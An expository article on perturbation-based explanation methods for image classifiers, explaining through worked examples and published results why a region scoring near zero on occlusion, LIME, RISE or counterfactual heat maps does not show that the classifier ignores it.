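# Inferring that an image region has no influence from perturbation-based explanations

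## What perturbation explanations measure, and what "no influence" can mean

Perturbation-based explanation methods are used to study which parts of an image a classifier depends on. They change part of the image, run the classifier again and compare the new output with the old one. Because they need only inputs and outputs, they work on any classifier, even one whose internals only its developer can inspect. The result is usually a heat map over the image, with strong colours where a change affected the output and pale colours elsewhere.

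People take a strong colour in these maps as a sign that the classifier depends on that part of the image, and a pale colour as a sign that it does not. The second inference is fragile because it is based on changes that had no effect, and any method tests only a tiny share of the possible changes.

Chest X-rays show why the inference matters. Many radiographs carry text or markers that differ between hospitals, and the patients differ too. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used data in which 34.2% of the images from one hospital carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from another. A rule that ranked patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 (a measure of ranking quality on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A classifier that can identify the hospital from the image therefore has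 a shortcut to the diagnosis. Suppose an auditor covers the hospital's watermark with a grey rectangle and the pneumonia score does not change. Whether this shows that the classifier does not use the watermark depends on what "use" means and on what else the auditor tried.

### From pixels to a heat map

An image classifier is a function f that takes the pixels of an image and returns a score for each class, often a probability. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and the output may be a single number, such as the score for pneumonia. The label is the class with the highest score or, if there is only one score, whether that score passes a threshold.

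*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) divides the usual procedure into five steps. First, the software splits the image into regions. A region can be any chosen set of pixels, such as a square patch, a segment that follows an outline, or a watermark. Second, the software creates a list of masks, each of which records which regions stay the same and which get new content. Third, it builds the altered image for each mask. Fourth, it runs the classifier on each altered image. Fifth, it turns the outputs into one number per region, the attribution score, which sets the region's colour on the heat map. In the simplest version, the attribution score is the classifier's original score minus its score after replacing the region.

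The new content is called the replacement, and it is most commonly a solid colour. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, also consider noise and blur, and they name the meaning of "delete" as the first problem with the approach. A pixel cannot be empty, so any replacement is itself image content to which the classifier responds. They argue that the meaning of an explanation depends in large part on how one varies the input.

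The choice of masks also matters, and in Pihlgren and Främling's comparison it mattered far more than the formula used in the last step. They divided each image into a 7-by-7 grid. Changing the 49 regions one at a time takes 49 altered images plus the original. There are 2^49 possible masks, about 563 trillion, and their largest runs used 8,000. When only one region changed at a time, all five formulas they tried had the same average quality score, 13.3%. With thousands of random masks, the four formulas that could use them scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. The quality metric compares how fast the class score falls when one covers the highest-scoring pixels first with how fast it falls when one covers the lowest-scoring first. It covers pixels with a single colour, so it cannot show what another replacement would have done.

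### Why a region can score near zero

A region may score near zero because the classifier does not use it or because the test missed its influence, and the heat map looks the same in both cases.

The method may never have changed the region, or never changed it on its own, and heat maps rarely mark untested regions in a separate colour. Regions go untested most easily when a method searches from coarse to fine to save computing time. In *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021) split the image into four blocks, score each block and subdivide only those that score above zero, so pixels inside a discarded block are never tested separately. This assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important blocks, which held in their experiments, though they concede that it can fail in theory.

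The method may also have tested only one replacement for the region. White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* that a blur or a generated in-fill can resemble the original so closely that the test underestimates the region's influence. The reference image in *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026), a method for very large images, keeps coarse content and removes fine detail. If a classifier reacted only to a region's average brightness, such a replacement could leave the score unchanged. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) swapped the laterality markers, which distinguish left from right, between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative radiograph. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one. A test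 that inserts only grey cannot measure the effect of inserting the other image's marker.

Finally, the method may have changed the region only while other evidence for the same prediction remained in the image. White and colleagues compare this with a firing squad in which each shot would have killed the prisoner on its own, so he would have died even if any one soldier had held fire. The same could plausibly happen with medical images. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, 2024) describes a classifier for enlarged hearts that uses both the heart and pacemakers, which often accompany the condition. If the pacemaker were covered, the classifier could still make the same prediction from the heart alone.

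### Four claims of increasing strength

Let r be the pixels of the region in the original image and s its context, meaning everything in the image outside the region. The original score is f(r, s). Somebody who looks at a pale region may have any of these claims in mind:

- No change under one replacement: f(v, s) = f(r, s) for one particular content v, such as grey.
- Not necessary: the prediction survives when the region's information is gone. An unchanged output supports this only if the replacement really removed the information. A light blur that leaves a watermark legible does not count.
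- No influence in this context: f(v, s) = f(r, s) for every content v.
- No influence in any context: f(v, t) = f(w, t) for every pair of contents v and w and every context t.

A single run of the classifier shows whether replacing the region with grey changes the output. Concluding that the region is "not necessary" also requires an argument about the replacement. The two claims of no influence are universal, so one replacement that changes the output refutes them, but no feasible number of unchanged outputs proves them. Exhaustive testing is possible in principle because digital images are finite in number, but a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels with 256 levels per channel has about 10^1,849 possible contents, far too many to test.

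Taken literally, "every content" is a strict standard. Fong and Vedaldi point out that particular inputs can drive a neural network to nonsensical outputs, so a region might fail the test on a pattern that no radiograph will ever contain. An auditor may reasonably settle for the weaker claim that the region has no influence for every plausible content, but the claim has to state which contents it covers. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) keeps the stronger version, in which an irrelevant feature makes no contribution "regardless of its value". In its example of a loan decision, telling an applicant that a higher income would have secured the credit does not rule out that skin colour also counted.

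The words "sufficient" and "necessary" can mislead here because neighbouring fields use them differently. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a set of features sufficient if every input that agrees with the original on those features gets the same prediction. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) calls pixels sufficient if the label survives when a mask hides all the others, which tests only one content for the rest of the image. In the logic-based work, a feature is necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, which is true exactly when some change to that feature alone alters the prediction. A feature that is not necessary in this sense has no influence in this context, at least on the label, which is a much stronger claim than that the label survives the feature's removal.

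Logicians also call a feature irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) describes such a feature as "absolutely unimportant for the prediction". That is true of the one prediction under study, but the feature can still influence the output for other inputs, as a small classifier in Marques-Silva and Huang shows. The classifier has four features with values 0 or 1, and it outputs 0 when all four are 0. The only minimal sufficient set for that prediction consists of features 2, 3 and 4, so feature 1 is irrelevant. But when feature 4 is 1 and features 2 and 3 are 0, changing feature 1 from 0 to 1 changes the output from 1 to 0.

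Experiments on whole collections of images can refute the strongest claim without settling the weaker ones. *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) describes chest X-rays to which the researchers added a symbol for each diagnosis, with a test set that puts the symbol on images of patients without the condition. If accuracy collapses on that set, the symbol influences the output in some contexts, but it could still have no influence in a given image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a similar test with pet photographs, training a network on images in which 80% of dogs and 20% of cats carried a watermark. Its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with the class. Heat maps did little to distinguish this network from others that had not learned the link, because five attribution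 methods, none of them based on covering regions, highlighted the watermark in all the networks.

### A worked example

Take a classifier whose score is 0.95 if region A or region B carries a certain mark, and 0.05 otherwise. A third region, C, plays no part in the rule. In the image at hand A and B both carry the mark. Covering a region means replacing it with plain grey, which carries no mark. Three regions allow eight masks:

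| Regions covered | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | 0 |
| A | 0.95 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.95 | 0 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| A, B and C | 0.05 | −0.90 |

A method that covers one region at a time runs only the cases in the top four rows. It gives every region an attribution of zero, so the heat map is uniformly pale, even though covering A and B together lowers the score by 0.90.

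The zeros for A are correct in this context, because nothing put into A changes the score as long as B carries the mark. The same holds for B. The mistake is to infer that A has no influence in any context. When B is blank, the content of A changes the score by 0.90. Only C has no influence in any context, since its content never changes the score. Showing that each region in a group has no influence also doesn't show that the group has none. Neither A nor B has any influence in this context, but the region made up of both has a large one.

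Covering regions in combination avoids this failure. Chockler and colleagues define a region's "degree of responsibility" as 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the smallest set of other regions that can be covered without changing the label, but that makes the label change once this region is covered too. For A, k is 1 because covering B is enough, so A scores 1/2, as does B. C scores 0 because no such set exists for it.

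Responsibility still relies on a single replacement, here grey. In a second image, neither A nor B carries the mark. The same classifier gives this image a score of 0.05, and the score stays at 0.05 under all eight masks because there is no mark for the grey to remove. All three regions therefore get a responsibility of zero. But pasting the mark into A raises the score to 0.95. A is not necessary for the prediction in this image, yet it has influence that even a complete set of grey masks cannot reveal.

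### Unchanged labels, unchanged scores and the tolerance

"No change" can refer to the label or to the score. If the threshold is 0.5 and covering a watermark lowers the pneumonia score from 0.95 to 0.60, the label stays the same. Someone who records only the label will count the watermark as harmless, although it might push the score over the threshold for a patient with fainter signs in the lungs. Mertes and colleagues require that an edit to irrelevant features preserve both the prediction and the distance to the decision boundary, the line at which the label flips.

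Average confidence can stay nearly the same even when some predicted labels change. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, switched off one internal component of an X-ray classifier, rather than a region of the image, and recorded confidence and predicted labels over 200 images. Mean confidence moved by less than 0.01, but the label changed for ten images.

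When the output is a score, requiring exact equality is too strict, because almost any edit to the image changes a neural network's output slightly. The test therefore needs a tolerance, the largest change that still counts as no change. "No influence in this context" then means that f(v, s) differs from f(r, s) by at most the tolerance for every content v. The tolerance should be fixed before the test, because afterwards one can always choose a value large enough to conclude that the region has no influence.

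Whether a change counts as an influence also depends on the scale used to measure it. DeGrave and colleagues measured in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. A fall of 5.63 in log odds can take a probability from about 0.94 to 0.06. Starting from a log odds of 12, the same fall takes it from 0.99999 to 0.998, which would count as no change under a tolerance of 0.01 in probability. White and colleagues, who look for regions that suffice for a diagnosis, count the effect as present whenever the probability exceeds 0.99, though users can choose another threshold. With the threshold at 0.99, a drop from 0.999 to 0.991 does not count as a change.

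For comparison, DeGrave and colleagues also swapped 1,000 random patches of the images, each the same size as the marker. No random swap lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and their p-value implies that four raised the negative image's score more. This is good evidence that the marker matters. The same test would be weak evidence that a marker has no influence. If a marker's effect fell within the range of the random patches, that would show only that it matters no more than they do, and some of them may matter a good deal.

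## Grey patches and random masks

The simplest perturbation method, occlusion, slides a grey patch over the image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, used it to test whether a network recognised objects or relied on their surroundings. They recorded the probability of the correct class at each position of the patch. In a picture of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, text on the bodywork produced the strongest activity in one late layer of the network, but the output was most sensitive to covering the wheel.

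*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) describes a typical set-up, in which a 29-by-29-pixel patch moves across a 224-by-224-pixel image three pixels at a time. This gives 66 positions in each direction and 4,356 altered images. The software then enlarges the 66-by-66 grid of attribution scores to the size of the image.

The patch covers every pixel at some point, but it is always the same grey, and the rest of the image is always intact. A score of zero therefore supports only the claim that replacing that region with grey made no difference while the rest of the image was visible. Occlusion finds redundant evidence only when one patch covers all of it, so the result depends on the patch size. Agarwal and Nguyen tried five sizes from 5 to 53 pixels across and got different heat maps for the same image.

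### Hiding many regions at once

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, hides several regions at a time. It first splits the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. It then greys out random sets of them, runs the classifier on each altered image and gives more weight to images closer to the original. Finally it fits a linear formula to the results:

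predicted score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

Here z_k is 1 if superpixel k is visible and 0 if it is grey, and the fitted weight w_k is the superpixel's attribution score. Agarwal and Nguyen used the default settings of 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images.

Some of LIME's zero weights come from the method rather than the classifier. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only K superpixels to have a non-zero weight, and they set K to 10 in their image example. If an image had 50 superpixels, the other 40 would get exactly zero, even if some of them had a measurable effect. Ribeiro and colleagues also mention a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Its predictions cannot be explained by hiding superpixels, presumably because every superpixel left visible still has the tone.

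RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaces the linear fit with an average. Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid of ones and zeros, drawn with equal probability. The software enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, shifts it by a random number of pixels and multiplies the image by it, which dims the hidden parts. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. The score of a region r is

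S(r) = (1 / (pN)) × Σ f(xᵢ) mᵢ(r), summed over masks i = 1 to N,

where xᵢ is the image under mask i, mᵢ(r) is 1 if the mask keeps the region and 0 if it hides it, and p is the probability of keeping it. This estimates the classifier's average output over the masks that keep r. As *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes, that reading ignores the enlargement step, which produces mask values between 0 and 1.

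In RISE, the equivalent of a near-zero attribution is a score close to the average over all masks, not a score of zero. If the masked images have an average score of 0.3, a region with no influence also scores about 0.3, because keeping it makes no difference.

### When the replacement resembles the original

Suppose a linear classifier's output is b plus the sum of each pixel value x_j times a weight w_j. Replacing pixel j with the value v changes the output by w_j(v − x_j). This change is zero if the pixel has no influence on the output (w_j = 0). It is also zero if the pixel's value was already v (x_j = v), even if that pixel has the largest weight.

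The usual grey for photographs is the average colour of the ImageNet collection, which *Hide and Seek* (2026) gives as 124, 116 and 104 on the red, green and blue channels. Placing a patch of this grey over tarmac of the same shade does not change the image. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) also notes that parts of an image may share the colour of a uniform replacement. Running the test once with black and once with white takes little extra computation and guards against this problem, because no pixel can match both.

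Blur has a related weakness. *Hide and Seek* blurs with a radius of 20 pixels and notes that this leaves a region's average colour largely intact. Petsiuk and colleagues avoid blur when they delete small regions, because a good classifier can often work out the missing detail from the surroundings and the coarse content that remains.

Agarwal and Nguyen measured how much evidence survives each kind of replacement. They took 1,000 bird photographs, replaced all the pixels of the bird and counted how often a classifier still named the right class:

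| Content in place of the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| original pixels | 92.3% |
| blur | 26.4% |
| grey | 13.3% |
| generated in-fill | 8.9% |
| noise | 4.4% |

They conclude that in-fills remove evidence more effectively than common techniques do. This is true of blur and grey, but noise left even fewer birds recognisable than in-fills did. The noise may have removed more evidence or just disrupted the classifier. The bird's outline also stays visible under blur, grey and noise, so some evidence can survive even when every original pixel is gone.

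In a separate test on 2,000 images, blurring the entire picture still left the correct class with an average probability of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess. For some of those images, a blur-based heat map could be pale everywhere because blurring did not remove the evidence the classifier used.

Generated in-fills can restore the object that the mask is meant to hide. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), which combines LIME with photorealistic in-fills, gives an example with three rose hips. The superpixels left thin traces of the fruit just outside the hidden area, and the in-filling network rebuilt the hips from those traces. When the researchers widened the hidden area by a few pixels, the network filled it with background instead, and the classifier's confidence dropped significantly. Without the wider mask, the hips could have looked unimportant because the test never removed them.

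### When the telling combination never comes up

An image with 64 segments has 2^64 possible masks, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a million masks per second, running them all would take roughly 585,000 years. Random sampling is still a sensible way to estimate an average as long as a region's effect appears in a fair share of the masks, but redundant evidence quickly reduces that share.

Suppose that ten regions carry the same mark, and that the classifier's score is 0.95 if at least one mark is visible and 0.05 otherwise. Each mask hides each region with probability one half. Hiding a particular region changes the score only if the mask also hides the other nine, which has a probability of (1/2)^9, or 1 in 512. The same calculation for other numbers of regions gives:

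| Redundant regions | Chance that a mask hides all the others | Expected cases in 4,000 masks | Average effect of hiding one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 2,000 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 250 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 7.8 | 0.0018 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.008 | 0.000002 |

With two regions, as in the earlier example of A and B, random masks easily reveal the effect. With ten regions, about eight of 4,000 masks are informative. The region stays visible in about half of those, so only about four altered images show the low score, and there is a 2% chance that none do.

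The sampling noise in RISE is much larger than this effect. Its formula divides by pN, the expected number of masks that keep a region, rather than the actual number. In 4,000 masks, the actual number typically differs from the expected 2,000 by about 32, which moves a score of 0.95 by about 0.015. The ten marked regions should score only 0.0009 higher than a region the classifier ignores. These figures treat the masks as plain ones and zeros. Dividing by the actual number would remove that source of noise, but the result would still depend on about four images. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that their maps are sometimes noisy because they sample only some of the masks.

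With twenty regions, more than 99% of runs would contain no informative mask. In those runs, all 4,000 outputs would be 0.95, just as if the classifier gave that score to every image, so neither a linear fit nor an average could recover any region's effect.

Hiding more of the image gives more informative cases. If each region is hidden with probability 0.9, a mask hides the other nine marked regions about 39% of the time, or in some 1,550 of 4,000 masks. Pihlgren and Främling describe "all but one" sampling, which keeps only one region visible at a time and needs only 50 runs on their 7-by-7 grid. In the example with ten marks, showing any marked region alone would bring the score back to 0.95, while showing any other region would leave it at 0.05. This scheme misses regions that work only together, such as an eye and a beak when the classifier needs both to raise the score.

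On Pihlgren and Främling's quality metric, "all but one" sampling averaged 14.9%, only slightly better than hiding one region at a time. They also tried a scheme that starts with nearly full and nearly empty masks. With 400 masks, it scored between 9.0% and 17.3%, depending on the attribution formula, while purely random masks scored between 22.3% and 24.1%. Random masks were therefore better on average over the 1,000 images, but this doesn't show that they would find heavily redundant evidence in a particular image. An auditor who wants to rule out a watermark's influence has reason to run the nearly full and nearly empty masks as well.

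### How the cuts and edges affect a score

The way the software divides the image determines which combinations it can test. Pihlgren and Främling compared a plain grid with SLIC, an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour. For the four formulas that can use random masks, switching from the grid to SLIC with the same soft-edged masks raised the average quality from 14.6–15.8% to 17.1–18.0%. Scoring each pixel separately, by blending the scores of nearby segments according to how strongly each segment's mask had covered that pixel, raised the range to 17.6–18.8%. Their tests always used the average colour as the replacement, so they don't show whether better segments make up for a poor replacement.

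Explanations can be better on average and still miss a detail. A soft-edged mask replaces the centre of a segment almost completely but leaves much of the original at its edges, so a small watermark on the border between two segments may stay legible when either segment is hidden. RISE reduces this risk by shifting its masks randomly, which puts the borders in different places each time.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares several strategies for using LIME on document images. It notes that the number of superpixels depends on both the image and the segmentation algorithm. That number determines how many combinations of superpixels can be masked, so the same number of masks can cover a much smaller share of the combinations for one document than for another.

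### When the replacement itself changes the output

Replacements can also cause the opposite error and make an unimportant region look important. A photograph with a grey rectangle in the middle is unlike most of a classifier's training images, so the output may change because of the rectangle rather than what it covers.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested this by placing a 53-by-53 patch in 1,000 images, outside the box that marked the object. Grey patches changed the probability of the correct class by 0.09 on average, and generated in-fills changed it by 0.04. In one photograph of a freight car, greying out part of the car lowered the probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there. The background can be legitimate evidence for a class, so a drop caused by a patch outside the box is not always an error. But the smaller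 effect of the in-fills suggests that the grey itself caused much of the drop, unless the in-fills restored useful background.

Masks can also create new shapes. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas may look like a balloon to the classifier. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME on 200 images, with 500 altered versions of each. The classifier gave about 20.5% of the altered images one of just three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood (a mushroom). With in-fills, the labels were spread almost evenly.

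Grey patches can also hide real influence. Agarwal and Nguyen found that LIME's grey images often scored close to zero whichever superpixels were hidden. When the score is already that low, hiding another important region can barely lower it. The fitted weights then depend largely on which random masks were drawn, and in some of their examples a new set of masks changed the heat map completely.

### Averaging over plausible contents

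One response is to stop looking for a single content that means "absent" and to average over many contents the region could plausibly have had. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, estimate the output without a region as

f(s) = Σ P(v | s) × f(v, s), summed over all contents v,

where s is the context and P(v | s) is the probability of content v given that context. The attribution score is the difference in log odds between the original output and this average.

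They slide a 10-by-10-pixel window across the image and, at each position, replace its contents with ten samples from a statistical model of the surrounding 14-by-14 patch. A 224-by-224-pixel image requires about 462,000 runs of the classifier. Processing an image took 20, 30 and 70 minutes on their three networks. *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results* (2018) criticises the amount of computation and the small size of the surrounding patch, because the same patch can mean different things in different scenes.

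Averaging also creates new ways for a region to score near zero. Zintgraf and colleagues say that a region gets a high score only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours. If a classifier relies on a long stripe, a patch in the middle of it may score low because the sampled contents continue the stripe. Zintgraf and colleagues consider this an advantage because it discounts redundant pixels, but it is a serious limitation for anyone trying to show that the classifier ignores the patch.

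Effects can also cancel. Suppose the original score is 0.5, half of the plausible contents give 0.1, and the other half give 0.9. The average is 0.5, so the attribution is zero, although each content changes the output by 0.4. Reporting the range of outputs alongside the average would reveal the cancellation. Detecting the effects of rare contents takes more samples. If a content that changes the output appears once in a hundred draws, ten draws will miss it about 90% of the time.

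*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) presents FIDO, which uses the same idea but searches over whole masks and fills the hidden parts with a generative network. FIDO gives each pixel a probability of being kept, draws masks from those probabilities and runs the classifier on the filled-in images. It then adjusts the probabilities so that a few original pixels are enough to keep the score high. The adjusted probabilities form the heat map. Chang and colleagues prefer this to looking for the smallest deletion that lowers the score, because an image can lose its label to any of 999 other classes and the deletion search therefore tends to find artefacts. Searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the score high have their own problems with redundancy.

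Chang and colleagues' results depend heavily on the measure. In one test, they cropped each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to the highlighted area and gave lower, better scores to small crops that the classifier still recognised. Their strongest in-filling network scored −0.021, against 0.836 for the average colour, 0.766 for blur and 0.728 for noise. When they compared the highlighted area with boxes drawn by people, the same in-fills did worst of the six they tried, with an error of 57.0%, while a fixed-size box in the centre of every image had an error of 46.9%. They argue, reasonably, that a small set of decisive pixels need not fill a box around the object, but this also means that comparing the highlighted area with the boxes reveals little about what the classifier used.

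In another test, they hid random pixels in 1,000 images and found that the correct class kept a higher probability with learned in-fills than with the average colour, blur or noise. They take this as a sign of better in-fills, since random gaps should not destroy the evidence. The probability could stay high because the filled images look natural or because the in-filling network has rebuilt the missing evidence. Only the first explanation would help to show that a region doesn't matter.

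Agarwal and Nguyen found a clear case of evidence reappearing. They asked an in-filling network of the kind FIDO uses to generate the background around 50 birds, and it pasted feathers and beaks into the scenery. For their simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's blur method, they therefore searched for the smallest area whose replacement removes the label, so that the network mostly has to paint over the object and not invent a background. They also added in-fills to the sliding patch, where the network fills the window at every position, and to LIME, where it fills random sets of superpixels. On 2,000 ImageNet images, in-fills improved all three methods:

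| Method | Box error, usual replacement | Box error, in-fill | Deletion score, usual replacement | Deletion score, in-fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.200 | 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.136 | 0.117 |
| Simplified blur method | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.153 | 0.131 |

The deletion score measures the class probability that remains as one removes pixels from highest-scoring to lowest, so lower is better. The gains are consistent but modest. Both measures mainly test whether the strong colours are in the right place, and neither tests whether the classifier ignores the pale regions.

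### Recent comparisons of replacements

The deletion score also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images and found that changing only the replacement substantially changed the methods' ranking. They also proved that this happens with a linear classifier, where occlusion and RISE are among the best methods if the pixels are set to zero, but other methods score best if noise is added instead.

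Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information and to keep the image similar to those the classifier was trained on. None of the existing replacements they tested did both, and neither did generated in-fills. Most replacements were not neutral, since the classifier still confidently predicted some class when they filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose using an image that produces no activity in the network's second-to-last layer, which balances the two aims better.

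In-fills also work poorly when the hidden area is large. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills the removed pixels with content for the class that the classifier ranked second. It stops at half the image, because beyond that point the generator often just adds another object of that class. In-fills are therefore least suited to masks that leave little of the image visible, which are the most useful for revealing redundant evidence. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) lists narrower uses in medicine, such as replacing a lesion with realistic healthy tissue.

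*Hide and Seek* uses seven replacements, including blur, solid colours, noise and a shift in hue, chosen so that they don't all introduce the same distortion. An auditor could apply such a set to a watermark, both alone and in combination with other regions. If the score stayed within the tolerance each time, the results would rule out more explanations than a single grey patch can. They would still cover only the seven replacements and the combinations tested, which might not include the marker from another hospital's X-rays.

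## Smallest masks and smallest counterfactual changes

Instead of running a fixed or random list of masks, some methods search for the smallest change to an image that alters the prediction, or the smallest part of the image that preserves it. The search can find informative combinations that random masks would almost never include. But because it is designed to minimise size, it leaves out any region that isn't needed to alter or preserve the prediction, even if that region influences it.

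### Deleting or keeping as little as possible

Fong and Vedaldi give each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it fully, usually with blur. In their "deletion game", the software looks for the mask that minimises

λ × (amount deleted) + (class score under the mask).

In the "preservation game", it minimises

λ × (amount kept) − (class score under the mask).

Here λ is a small positive number that sets the penalty per pixel. The software starts the deletion game with a blurred disc in the centre of the image, just large enough to remove 99% of the score, and adjusts the mask in 300 small steps.

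In the deletion game, deleting a further region improves the objective only if it lowers the score by more than λ times the region's size. Fong and Vedaldi set λ to 0.0001 and use a mask of 28 by 28 cells. If we ignore their extra penalty for ragged masks, the search deletes another 50 cells, about 6% of the image, only if that lowers the score by more than 0.005. Once the score is close to zero, no further deletion can lower it enough to improve the objective.

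The search can also leave out regions with large effects. Take again the classifier that gives a score of 0.95 if region A or region B carries a mark and 0.05 otherwise, and compare it with one that requires the mark in both regions. In the image, A and B both carry the mark, and covering a region removes it:

| Rule | Smallest deletion that lowers the score | Smallest part that keeps the score |
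|---|---|---|
| mark in A or B | A and B | A alone, or B alone |
| mark in A and B | A alone, or B alone | A and B |

Under the "and" rule, the deletion search might cover A and leave B untouched, although covering B alone would also lower the score by 0.90. Under the "or" rule, the preservation search might keep A and cover B, although keeping B instead would work just as well. If A is slightly smaller than B, the size penalty favours A, so repeated searches may never select B.

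In the preservation game, the final image is blurred everywhere except in the kept part, and the score stays high. If the blur really removed the information, the blurred pixels, taken together, are not necessary for the score. The final image in the deletion game leaves the undeleted pixels unchanged, so it is no evidence that they lack influence.

A region can also stay outside a deletion mask because its presence lowers the class score. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's photographs, blurring a box around a truck's back bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850. Deleting the bumper therefore doesn't help a search for a mask that lowers the score, even though the deletion changes the score by 0.133.

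Sometimes the search changes the prediction without touching the object. When the replacement was a constant colour, one mask created sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky instead of deleting the pole in the picture. Fong and Vedaldi discourage such artefacts by shifting the mask randomly by a few pixels during the search and by penalising irregular shapes. These penalties have a drawback. Fong and Vedaldi report that the method did not produce clear maps when objects were very small, as a hospital's watermark on a radiograph often is.

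### Fixing the size in advance

A given value of λ is hard to interpret because it weighs an area against a score. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi therefore fix the area first. For each of six areas, from 5% to 80% of the image, the software searches for the smooth mask that keeps the class score highest when everything outside it is blurred. It then reports the smallest area at which the score reaches a chosen level, by default the score of the whole image. They call the result an extremal perturbation.

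An extremal perturbation also supports the claim that no smaller smooth mask reaches the chosen score, assuming that the search found the best mask for each area. With only six areas tested, a result of 10% shows only that 5% was too little, and 7% might have been enough. The claim doesn't cover masks of the same size, so one in a completely different part of the image could preserve the score equally well.

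In a photograph of a porcupine, keeping the best 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the whole image did. Since blurring the other 85% raised the score, the classifier responds to that part too, even though the search for a high score left it out.

Fong and colleagues also checked whether the score rises steadily as the mask grows, and found that it did in 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images. They checked only areas smaller than the smallest sufficient one. If that area is 5% or 10% of the image, their default list contains at most one smaller area, so there is nothing to compare. The figure is therefore weak evidence about the pixels outside the final mask.

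### CLEAR Image and minimal counterfactuals

A counterfactual image is an edited version of the original that receives a different label. White and colleagues call it minimal if undoing any one of the edits would bring the original label back. Like a deletion mask, a minimal counterfactual shows one way to change the prediction, and a segment it leaves alone may belong to another. White and colleagues argue that an explanation should therefore also include an equation that relates the segments to the output. Their method, CLEAR Image, works as follows:

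1. A generative network turns an X-ray with signs of disease into a contrast image, a version of the same X-ray that looks healthy.
2. The software subtracts one image from the other to get a "difference mask", which shows where the generator changed the image, and uses it to define segments.
3. It swaps segments of the original for the matching segments of the contrast image, in every combination of one, two, three or four, and runs the classifier on each result.
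4. It adds images with random swaps and fits a logistic regression to the classifier's outputs.
5. It compares the regression's predictions with the classifier's actual outputs on the counterfactual images.

The regression has the form

probability of disease = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), with t = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_n z_n,

where z_k is 1 if segment k has its original content and 0 if it has the healthy content. The probability levels off near 1 as t grows, so one segment can make another superfluous. LIME's linear formula cannot represent this, because each segment adds the same amount whatever the others show.

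For one X-ray, the intercept b is −4.9, so with healthy content in every segment, t is −4.9 and the probability of disease is about 0.01. Segment 9 has a weight of 11.7, so restoring its original content raises t to 6.8 and the probability to about 0.999. White and colleagues call a segment sufficient if it raises the probability above 0.99 on its own, which requires t to exceed 4.6. Segment 11 also meets this condition, so the X-ray contains redundant evidence.

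A test of single segments could miss the influence of segment 9. By the same figures, segment 11's weight must be above 9.5, since that segment is sufficient on its own. If none of the other weights is negative, replacing only segment 9 in the original X-ray leaves t above 4.6, so the probability falls by less than 0.01. To make the classifier label this X-ray healthy, the software had to replace segments 4, 9, 11 and 12 together. The regression predicted a probability of 0.08 for that combination, and the classifier gave 0.09.

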